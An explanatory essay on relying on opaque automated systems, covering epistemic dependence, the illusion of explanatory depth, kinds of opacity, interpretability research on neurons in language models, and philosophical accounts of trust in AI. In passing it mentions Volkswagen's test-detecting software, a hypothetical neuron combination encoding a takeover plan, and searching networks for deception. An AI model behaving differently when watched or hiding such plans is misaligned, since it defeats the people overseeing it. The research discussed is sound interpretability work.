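# Relying on automated systems that people do not understand

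## Using machines without knowing how they work

People rely every day on automated systems, which are machines and computer programs that carry out tasks with little direct human control. Few of the people who depend on systems such as cars, lifts, aircraft, credit scores and AI chatbots could explain how they work. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers study when such reliance is reasonable, how it affects people, and how well a person can oversee a system without understanding it.

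People relied on machines they did not understand before computers existed. In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), which began as a lecture in Munich, the German sociologist Max Weber used the streetcar as an example. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea what sets the car in motion and does not need to know. He counts on the car's behaviour and plans his own around it. Weber thought the same was true of money, and bet that almost every economist in the audience would give a different answer if asked why money buys more at one time and less at another. He argued that people who make their own tools and find their own food know far more about the things they depend on than the passenger does.

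On Weber's account, the passenger has gained something else from science, the conviction that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". The passenger assumes that no mysterious force moves the car, and that people can in principle master by calculation whatever does. Weber called this change the disenchantment of the world. He was careful to write "knowledge or belief", and the distinction matters because a passenger can believe this for a lifetime without ever testing it.

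A *user*, such as a passenger, relies on a system for their own ends. A *supervisor*, such as a pilot monitoring an autopilot, is responsible for watching a system and correcting or stopping it. A *decision subject* is a person about whom a system decides or advises, such as a loan applicant whose bank consults a credit score. Not knowing how the system works causes different problems for each of them. Users can often judge a system by its results and stop using it if the results are bad. Supervisors have to recognise a failure in time to act, which may require some idea of how the machine goes wrong. The loan applicant did not choose the scoring system, may never see it, and needs grounds to challenge the result.

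"Understanding" is also ambiguous. *Functional understanding* is knowing what a system does and how to operate it, while *mechanistic understanding* is knowing how the system's parts produce what it does. The psychologists Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral point out in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) that ordinary English uses the same words for both. Someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Occasionally people understand a device's mechanism better than its function. Archaeologists, for example, have examined the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, without being sure exactly what it was for.

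People understand machines to different degrees, and a little understanding is enough for many purposes. A cyclist can ride a bicycle, notice that the chain has come loose and look up the repair without fully understanding how a bicycle works.

### Depending on what other people know

Other people each hold part of the knowledge that the cyclist lacks. Psychologists call this the *division of cognitive labour*, in which each member of a society masters a small part of what the society knows and relies on others for the rest. The Yale psychologist Frank Keil shows how far it extends in *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box. Is There a Cost?* (2026). He tells the story of Thomas Thwaites, a British designer who tried to build an electric toaster from raw materials and published a book about the attempt in 2011. Thwaites needed experts to tell him where to find copper, iron and nickel.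 One of them warned him that even at the best mines he would probably have to sift a ton of material for each metal. A miner eventually gave him 40 kilograms of iron ore. His home-made furnace produced iron too poor to use, so he resorted to microwaves, and his attempt to make plastic failed.

In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil wrote that people have only skeletal expectations about how things behave, and supplement them by judging and using what others know. He added in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that professional scientists may not be so different. Their explanations also have gaps, and science succeeds partly because scientists learn to draw on other people's understanding.

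The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe something without having evidence for it oneself. He believed, for example, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, though he had no evidence for this himself. Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim and a layperson has none. Hardwig held that the layperson can still be justified in believing the claim, provided they have good grounds for thinking that the expert's belief is well founded.

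B's reasons are about A, for example that A has the training and has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig held that these reasons are enough even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, cannot weigh A's evidence and would not understand it. He gave his own belief in relativity as an example, since he had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the physics.

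Hardwig had two main arguments that relying on others for one's beliefs can be rational. If it were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them would depend on others for a larger share of what they believed. And a person who refused to rely on anyone would have time to form only crude and untested opinions on most subjects, which would make their beliefs less rational. Experts also rely on others. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent something like 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

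Hardwig conceded to the sceptic that an impostor can fool a careful layperson. He also accepted that when experts disagree and no one can rank them, the layperson has no rational way to choose and should suspend judgement if possible. In his view, laypeople may also refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions count for more from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because the expert can test the argument directly and does not have to rely on the character of the person making it.

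Hardwig's claim that B has no *evidence* for *p* has met resistance. He argued that the case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), rejects this claim but keeps the rest of Hardwig's view, and thinks that doing so removes the appearance of paradox. The dispute matters little for a streetcar passenger, because both philosophers accept that people depend on experts and can do so rationally.

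Hardwig was writing about belief in what experts say, so applying his argument to machines takes an extra step. It applies to the streetcar because engineers designed the car and mechanics maintain it, and the passenger has reason to think that they know their work. A long record of uneventful journeys also gives the passenger direct evidence about the car. But Hardwig insisted that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. If nobody can explain how a machine works, the chain has to end in something else, such as a record of tests. Hardwig's argument also qualifies Weber's. The passenger could perhaps learn how any one machine works, but life is too short to learn them all, and some may be beyond a given person's abilities.

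### The illusion of explanatory depth

Relying on others sensibly requires some idea of where one's own knowledge stops. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Keil reported a series of experiments which suggested that people have a poor idea of this where mechanisms are concerned. Christian Gaviria and Javier Corredor, in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), set out the procedure:

1. The experimenters taught participants to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
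2. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The second ratings were lower than the first. A later estimate from two of the studies put the drop at about half a standard deviation. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they can explain a mechanism in more detail than they can.

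They also tested other kinds of knowledge, and the results distinguish the finding from general overconfidence. People overestimated their knowledge less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for narratives, such as the plots of films. They did not overestimate their knowledge of procedures, such as how to cook pasta. One explanation is that people know routine procedures well and recall them easily. For mechanisms, Keil's account is that people recognise the general pattern of cause and effect and mistake this for the ability to explain the details.

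Education does not stop people from overestimating their understanding, but it may change which subjects they overestimate. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday matters such as how Wi-Fi works.

Critics have questioned what the drop in ratings measures. Participants may first take "how well do you understand a zipper?" as a question about using zippers, answer it accurately, and realize that the experimenter meant the mechanism only when they have to write an explanation. Graham Silk-Eglit and Kenneth Kurtz, in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011), tested this with 83 undergraduates. Some received the original instructions, and others were told from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. In the second group, the illusion vanished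 for a manual air pump and shrank for a zipper.

Zemla and Corral found a similar confusion without asking for explanations. They showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices, either whole or with the parts exposed, and asked how well the students understood each one. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with exposed parts. The students may have given the lower ratings only because they saw parts they did not recognise, so a second experiment used no pictures. Instead, students judged true-or-false statements about unrelated things before rating the devices. The average rating was 4.84 after statements about mechanisms and 5.10 after statements about functions. Students who saw no statements gave an average of 5.11, which fits the idea that people think of function unless something prompts them otherwise. However, the mechanism statements were also harder,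 which may have lowered the students' confidence in general.

Confusing what a device does with how it works cannot fully explain the illusion of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function, although the effect may have been somewhat smaller there. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people know more than they manage to write down, so they asked some participants to compare each device with similar things before explaining it. Making these comparisons did not deepen the explanations.

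Another objection is that trying to explain one thing makes people less confident that they understand other things too, so the exercise may not just expose gaps in their knowledge of that thing. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Ethan Meyers, Jeremy Gretton and colleagues had people rate how well they understood six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In the second of three experiments, the average rating fell by 0.36 points for the device a person had explained and by 0.44 for the other five. Ratings fell by 0.19 in a control group, who copied out a description of a room instead. The third experiment mixed devices with snow, earthquakes and economic policy, and the corresponding falls were 0.21, 0.42 and 0.15. Failing to explain one thing, such as a speedometer, seems to make people doubt that they understand unrelated things, such as how snow forms.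 Meyers and colleagues could not tell whether people generalise from one exposed illusion to others or were overconfident about everything to begin with.

These results weaken the original claim somewhat. Part of the drop in ratings comes from asking people twice, and after subtracting the control group's drop, the remaining drop for the explained item is small, at 0.17 points in one experiment and 0.06 in the other. That may understate the effect, because these participants neither answered a diagnostic question nor read an expert's account before rating themselves again. Misreading the question does not explain the whole drop, because the second and third experiments told people in advance that "understanding" meant being able to give the whole causal chain, and ratings still fell further among those who had to explain something.

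The best-supported finding is that people's explanations of everyday mechanisms are shallow. Zemla and Corral cite a study by Rebecca Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly place the pedals, chain and frame of a bicycle. It is also fairly clear that, in everyday life, people feel they understand a device better when it is familiar and they have used it. This is mostly harmless for a user until the device breaks. It would matter more for a supervisor, who might wrongly believe, after years of smooth operation, that they know how the machine fails. The point about supervisors is conjecture, however, because the participants here were students and online volunteers thinking mainly about household objects.

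People may also mistake someone else's knowledge for their own. Zemla and Corral review experiments in which participants thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, and others in which access to the internet had the same effect. AI chatbots can produce a fluent explanation of nearly anything, so they probably encourage the same mistake, perhaps more strongly than search results do.

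Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Keil, in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), add that AI can mislead by being accurate, because people tend to feel that a model that predicts well also explains. They give ChatGPT as an example, since it often predicts well although almost nobody understands it. The error predates computers. In the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but gave a reason that would have failed on slight variants of the problem. The essay also describes an "illusion of explanatory completeness", in which people (Weber's passenger could easily be one of them) admit that they do not fully understand a thing but assume that the best experts do.

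In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), Daniel Heck doubts that "illusion" is the right word for this, because scientific explanations are always incomplete and a scientist who treats every theory as provisional already knows that. Heck has a point, since an incomplete explanation becomes an illusion only when someone takes it to be complete. The zipper experiments at least compare how well people think they understand zippers before and after trying to explain them. For chatbots, the case for an illusion so far rests on analogy with the internet studies and on examples like Newton's.

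### Sealed devices

Even if people have never understood their machines in much depth, Keil argues in a 2026 essay that something has changed since the streetcar. He describes everyday technology as turning into black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose workings the person cannot see or does not grasp. A curious owner of an early electrical device could see and touch its valves, capacitors and resistors, and could learn something by removing one and watching what happened. Integrated circuits ended this kind of learning, because a modern chip holds billions of components and looking at it reveals almost nothing about what it does.

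Keil worries mainly about children, who look for the hidden parts of things before they start school but today can mostly see only the outsides. He adapted the essay from his book *The Disappearance of Insight*. *Book Review* (2026), in Random Lengths News, quotes his finding that children who tinker more come up with more new solutions to problems. It also repeats his example of an electronic toy saxophone. The toy's notes rise as the fingers move down the keys, the reverse of a real saxophone, so it teaches children something false about how instruments work.

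Keil acknowledges that the evidence for wider harm is thin. He ends the essay by leaving open whether the effects on children's thinking will be bad, good or negligible. The reviewer complained that he hedges so much that his book leaves readers little more convinced than before. Evidence that tinkering helps children solve problems does not show that a generation with fewer things to take apart reasons worse about cause and effect, since children may find other things to tinker with, including software. Zemla and Corral's pictures suggest a more modest harm. People who saw the insides of a device gave lower estimates of their own understanding, so owners of sealed devices may be less aware of how much they do not know.

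Simple controls allow most people to use complex tools. If drivers had to understand fuel injection, or phone owners had to understand radio protocols, many would go without. This is a good reason to keep controls simple, but it doesn't answer Keil's complaint, which is about the inside of the machine. An old radio was easy to use, with a couple of knobs on the front, and its owner could still see the mechanism by unscrewing the back. Phone owners can't see how the chip works by opening the case, and most will never miss being able to. The loss falls on those who would have looked, some of whom might have become the engineers and supervisors on whom everyone else depends.

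## What makes a system a black box, and for whom

The chip in a sealed phone is a black box to the phone's owner, but much less of one to the engineers who designed it, because they have circuit diagrams and test results. *Opacity* is what makes a system a black box, and calling a system opaque is not very informative without specifying to whom. Hajo Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people debating AI can use "opacity" to mean either a property of the systems or the situation of the humans who deal with them. The second meaning fits a car engine better, because a mechanic recognises a worn bearing from a knocking noise that means nothing to the driver of the same car.

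Whether a system is a black box also depends on what the person is trying to do. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, who discard all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second. Some of them have considered giving the sorting to a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples. The network might be transparent enough for a physicist who only wants fast sorting at a known error rate, but it would be opaque to a colleague who needs to know why it kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists have called the prospect "a nightmare". A system is opaque to a person when they lack the knowledge of its workings that their purpose requires.

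### Secrecy, skill and learned rules

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Companies and governments keep some systems secret, as when a lender refuses to publish its scoring formula. Other systems are open to inspection, but only people with technical training can read the code. Finally, some machine-learning models work in ways that even an expert with full access struggles to follow. The remedies differ by cause. A law can force a company to disclose its code, and someone who cannot read code can hire a person who can, but neither helps much when experts struggle to follow the model.

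One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise a 9 might mention a closed loop on top of a stem. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers are right, and Burrell argued that the steps the trained network follows need not correspond to loops, stems or anything else a person would name.

In Burrell's scheme, a car engine is opaque to drivers who lack the skill to understand it, and a garage can supply that skill. Volkswagen's diesel cars were opaque because the company concealed how they worked. It installed engine software that recognised official emissions tests, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection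 Agency, which accused Volkswagen in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy between test and road emissions in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

Volkswagen's engineers understood this software, but regulators did not, because the company kept it secret and also misled them. When a company refuses to show its code, the regulator at least knows that information is missing, whereas Volkswagen supplied convincing but false results. The official test treated the car as a black box, comparing what went in with what came out, and assumed that a car behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Skilled outsiders could largely understand the software once they had the code. *How They Did It* (2017), by Moritz Contag and colleagues, examined about 900 versions of engine-control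 software and found a potential cheating mechanism in more than 400 of them.

### Steps that no one could survey

With the engine and the emissions software, somebody knew how the machine worked. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, wrote about processes that nobody could follow in full. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. An engine is opaque to most drivers only in the weaker sense, since they could learn how it works. A large computer simulation does so many calculations, so fast, that no person or group could reproduce them. Humphreys thought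 this was new in science, because before the 1940s scientists could not automate the steps from a theory to its applications in a way that put some of those steps beyond human reach.

The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant", and Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, doubts that the word is adequate. Suppose a climate simulation gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. If the relevant elements are large, such as the state of the modelled climate at each date, there may be few enough for scientists to inspect. If they are single additions and multiplications, no one could know them all, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Iñaki San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that opacity comes in degrees, but keeps closer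 to Humphreys's terms.

Beisbart's version seems better, because a person can check every step of a process without understanding it. Creel observes that speed is not the real obstacle. The simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the record afterwards. Someone could in principle print out a long computation and read it line by line, though for some programs this would take more than a lifetime. Even then, the reader might not see how the steps combined to produce the result, or how much each contributed.

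### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel separates three things that a person might know about a program. One is the algorithm, the general rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Another is how the code carries out that rule. The last is what happened in a particular run, on a particular machine with particular data. (Creel's term for knowledge of the algorithm is "functional transparency", which asks for far more than the functional understanding of someone who can operate a phone.)

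A person can have any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the expansion of the universe, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about, even though cosmologists knew what the packages were supposed to compute. Someone who understands the code may still not know what happened during a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and studying the code would not reveal that this had happened on a given flight.

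Large software systems are often opaque at the level of code. An essay in Eurozine traces complaints about this back to the 1960s. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that teams built such systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. He later described a program of about 10,000 lines that simulated the world economy, which he thought no one could ever properly comprehend. The Firefox browser has about ten million lines. Creel adds that code becomes more opaque through *kludges*, local fixes that programmers add only because they make the program work. Climate models accumulate kludges as scientists join models of oceans, clouds and ice together, and after enough of them even the overall algorithm may differ from the documented one.

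A neural network is opaque in nearly the opposite way to the cosmologists' software. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its makers choose the layout, the training data and the procedure that adjusts the connection strengths, of which there may be billions, but not the rules that the finished network follows. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see. In Creel's terms, they can read the code and record the run, but they do not know the algorithm that the network has learned.

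### Does AI differ in kind?

These differences lie behind a common argument that relying on AI is unlike relying on any earlier machine. On this view, people who don't understand engines can still reasonably rely on cars because engineers understand them, but the same justification doesn't extend to large AI models because no one understands them. Hardwig's view that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence gives the argument some support.

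The claim that someone understands a car is open to doubt. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argued in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that many engineered systems are already too complex for any one person to understand. Engineers build new parts on top of old ones, connect systems that were once separate and add exceptions for rare cases, until the whole behaves in ways none of them expected. He suggested studying such systems somewhat as a naturalist studies living things, by collecting their oddities. The Eurozine essay describes a smaller case, in which the operation of Scotland's largest telescope depended heavily on one retired computer scientist who had learned the different layers of its technology in his spare time.

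A defender of the argument can reply that the division of cognitive labour covers the car, since some engineer understands each part. In 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem predicted machines that it would not cover, because no one would understand their structure. A trained neural network looks like such a machine. No one ever wrote down a reason for the strength of a connection in it, whereas someone once knew what each kludge in a climate model was for, even if that person has since retired.

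This difference seems real, though its practical importance varies. If the programmer who knew why an old program rejects certain payments has retired, a bank employee may be as unable to find the reason as if there had never been one. Programs that learn from data are also not always harder to follow than those that don't. The Eurozine essay describes a hypothetical chess program that uses no machine learning and is built as a tree of every possible move. Checking it by hand would mean checking about 10^120 games, and a simple learned program would be easy to check by comparison.

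It may also have been reasonable to rely on machines that no one could explain. Dean Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood how, and that efforts to explain them led to thermodynamics. Philosophers disagree about whether reliance on an opaque system can be justified. Warren von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that trust requires transparency, while the computational reliabilists described by Durán and Pozzi (2025) in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* accept opacity and look for other signs that a system is reliable.

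### What researchers can read inside a network

The remaining claim, that no one understands a large model, is partly a question of fact, and the facts have changed during 2026. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how the parts of a trained network produce its behavior. They began by studying what made individual neurons respond. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

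The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated ones in overlapping combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". No single neuron has a meaning, and because combinations far outnumber neurons, a network with tens of thousands of neurons could represent millions of concepts. If this theory is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying the network. They usually do this by training a second model, often a *sparse autoencoder*, that approximates the first with the concepts separated.

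In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had proposed this explanation, largely withdrew it. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can be understood as they are. According to the essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata noticed this in about five seconds, after spending thousands of hours on the network. A later revision of the essay adds that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

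Cammarata's broader idea is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, as a tree branch grows twigs. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then picked up "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on seemingly random strings in web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when decoded. Its behaviour had seemed opaque partly because the observer had not thought to decode the strings.

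In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret originally, but 99 to 100% were after improvements to the network's architecture, with no change in its size or training data.

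Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 90% directly with the 1.7% that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because the 2023 figure came from an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, from a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase from 1.7%, and the network itself has not changed since 2023.

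Other groups have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so translating the network into a second model does not make the description sparser. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

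*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

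Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". One reader will see a single job in the "John" neuron (say "John"), while another will see two facts that happen to share a name. Even by a strict definition, the older view that networks are arbitrary tangles now looks wrong for many neurons, and Burrell's point that learned steps need not match anything a person would name holds less often than it once seemed to.

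### From neurons to behaviour

People can sometimes predict what a system will do if they know what its parts respond to. *Introducing Activation Atlases*, an earlier project by OpenAI and Google, mapped what the neurons of an image-recognition network represent in combination. The network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by their shape and partly by the food around them, with noodles counting in favour of a wok. The researchers therefore predicted that adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan would make the network mistake the pan for a wok, and it did so 45% of the time. Tests on ordinary pictures could easily have missed this error, because noodles in those pictures are usually in a wok.

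That success concerned one weakness that the researchers happened to find. Listing all the ways a network might go wrong is much harder, because behaviour comes from many neurons acting together. Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one for socks. A correct label for each neuron would not reveal the plan. A description of a neuron's usual work may also omit a rare use that matters to someone checking for danger. Tigges and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron for Colorado with an occasional "tornado" mode.

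The connections between parts can mislead as well. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a single-layer language model to study connections that look important but are useless or harmful to its performance. Such connections can arise because the network sends many signals through a narrow shared channel. Two components that never act together in practice may still have a strong connection, and someone reading the network like a program would wrongly assume that the connection matters. If so, knowing what every neuron represents would still not be enough to explain how the model works.

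Cammarata expects understanding to build on itself, because each neuron that researchers identify narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. If so, mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague thing, such as deception. Reading neurons and circuits might even be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata calls this suggestion highly speculative. Mowshowitz thinks the results do not show that the field is close to being solved.

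"No one understands a large model" is now too sweeping if it means that the parts are unreadable, but it remains true for someone who wants to predict how the model will behave in circumstances nobody has tried. Engineers often cannot predict this for a large conventional program either. They have an advantage when it fails, though, because they can usually trace the failure to code that a person wrote for some reason, and sometimes they can still ask that person about it.

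## Reliance and trust

Many philosophers hold that people can trust one another but can only rely on machines, partly because machines cannot answer for their mistakes as a programmer can, by explaining a faulty line of code, apologising and taking the blame. *Reliance* is acting on the assumption that something will perform as expected. It does not require believing that it will, since a climber halfway up a cliff relies on the rope even if she fears it will snap. Most philosophers define *trust* as reliance plus a further attitude, but they disagree about what that attitude is and whether anyone can have it towards a machine.

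### Disappointment and betrayal

Most of this debate starts from the distinction between reliance and trust that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a colleague who passes his door every day at five minutes to noon, which Nguyen starts using as his signal to go and teach. If the colleague does not appear one day, Nguyen may be disappointed, but he has no reasonable complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and then failed to, he would feel betrayed, because he would then have trusted the colleague as well as relied on them. Baier's own example was Immanuel Kant's neighbours in Königsberg, who supposedly relied on his regular walk to time parts of their day, without trusting him.

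Baier thought that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, and that people feel betrayed when they discover it was missing. Later philosophers found counterexamples. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for being professional, without expecting goodwill. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting them.

Karen Jones replaces goodwill with responsiveness in her account of trustworthiness. A trustworthy person, she argues, treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person is counting on them to do. She imagines a world of moral, rational people who can read each other perfectly but never respond in this way. They would be safe and could predict one another, but none of them could get another's help just by counting on it.

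Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude is appropriate if there is no commitment. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts a doctor to repair a car. Hawley's account also explains the Königsberg case, because Kant had not committed himself to keeping anyone's time.

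On all these accounts, good performance is not enough for trust. The philosopher Nancy Potter described a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The staff can rely on him as long as the fear lasts, but they do not trust him if they know his motive.

### The argument that no one can trust AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these ideas to machines. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trustworthiness in AI technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. The guidelines had some influence: *Keep Trusting*, a paper on the same debate, describes them as an inspiration for the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Ryan's argument has roughly these steps:

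1. To trust something is more than to be confident that it will perform. It is also to expect it to act out of goodwill, or because it ought to.
2. Only something that can care about the person counting on it can act out of goodwill. Only something that can understand an obligation, and answer for breaking it, can act because it ought to.
3. AI systems can do neither. Designers can program them to imitate concern, but nothing matters to them, and the people who build and use them bear the responsibility for what they do.
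4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan says that people who believe they trust AI have "misplaced trust". DeCamp and Tilburt, two critics of medical AI, call this a category error, which means treating a thing as a kind of thing it is not. Ryan accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its failures. He also accepts that AI fits a "rational" account of trust, on which trusting something just means predicting from its past behaviour that it will perform well. But he thinks this account describes only reliance, because it implies that the staff can trust the sexist employer.

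Some philosophers reject the third step. Durán and Pozzi list several who credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency, or even with commitments. Ryan was also writing in 2020 about systems built for specific tasks, whereas chatbots now discuss almost anything and readily apologise for mistakes. Their fluency alone does not refute him, because an apology does not show that a system cares about the mistake or can answer for it.

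The first step is more doubtful, because philosophers arrived at it by thinking about pairs of people. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that applying the concept to machines is a choice that needs a justification. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, offers one, arguing that trust has a function that is missing when people deal with AI. Viehoff (2023) explains the idea in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*: people can motivate one another by showing trust, but they cannot motivate a phone that way. This is a good reason to have a word for trust between people, but it does not show that people's attitude to machines is never more than reliance.

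### Trust in makers, and trust without checking

Talk about trusting machines can be understood as talk about trusting their makers. Sanford Goldberg holds that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is holding its manufacturer to account. Durán and Pozzi attribute a similar view to Margit Sutrop, that trust in AI is trust in its designers and developers. Ryan can agree with both, since he says that people who use the auction site eBay rely on its software but trust the company to keep the auctions fair and deal with fraud.

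Their view does not cover every case, as Nguyen shows with an old climbing rope. The climber wants to know whether the rope is still sound after years of falls and wear, and the manufacturer's good intentions do not guarantee that it is. People also talk of trusting the ground, which nobody designed. Machine learning poses a further difficulty, because the makers may not understand their system well enough to answer for everything it does.

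Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, disagree with the sceptics more directly. They were answering the philosopher Joshua Hatherley, who had made an argument about AI in medicine much like Ryan's. According to Viehoff, they say a person has "simple trust" in a system when they are willing to rely on it for some goal and plan to do so without seeking further information about whether it can do the job. This kind of trust, reliance without monitoring, can be placed in a person or a machine.

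Ferrario and Loi conclude from this idea, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, that the public can trust AI in medicine only if it trusts doctors not to trust the AI completely. Patients then don't have to check the diagnosis themselves, because the doctor supervises the system and still checks it.

Defining trust by the absence of monitoring has some odd results. Viehoff points out that Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they stopped checking whether he was on time, and mentions cases, described by Gordon, in which one person seems to trust another while still monitoring them. The definition would also count loan applicants who cannot monitor a credit-scoring system as trusting it, even if they deeply distrust it. Excluding them requires adding that a person who trusts is *willing* to go without checking, which makes trust partly a state of mind again.

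### Trust as not questioning

For Nguyen, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept this. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but tests it first, and so does not trust it. The same person trusts a pavement and walks along it thinking about something else.

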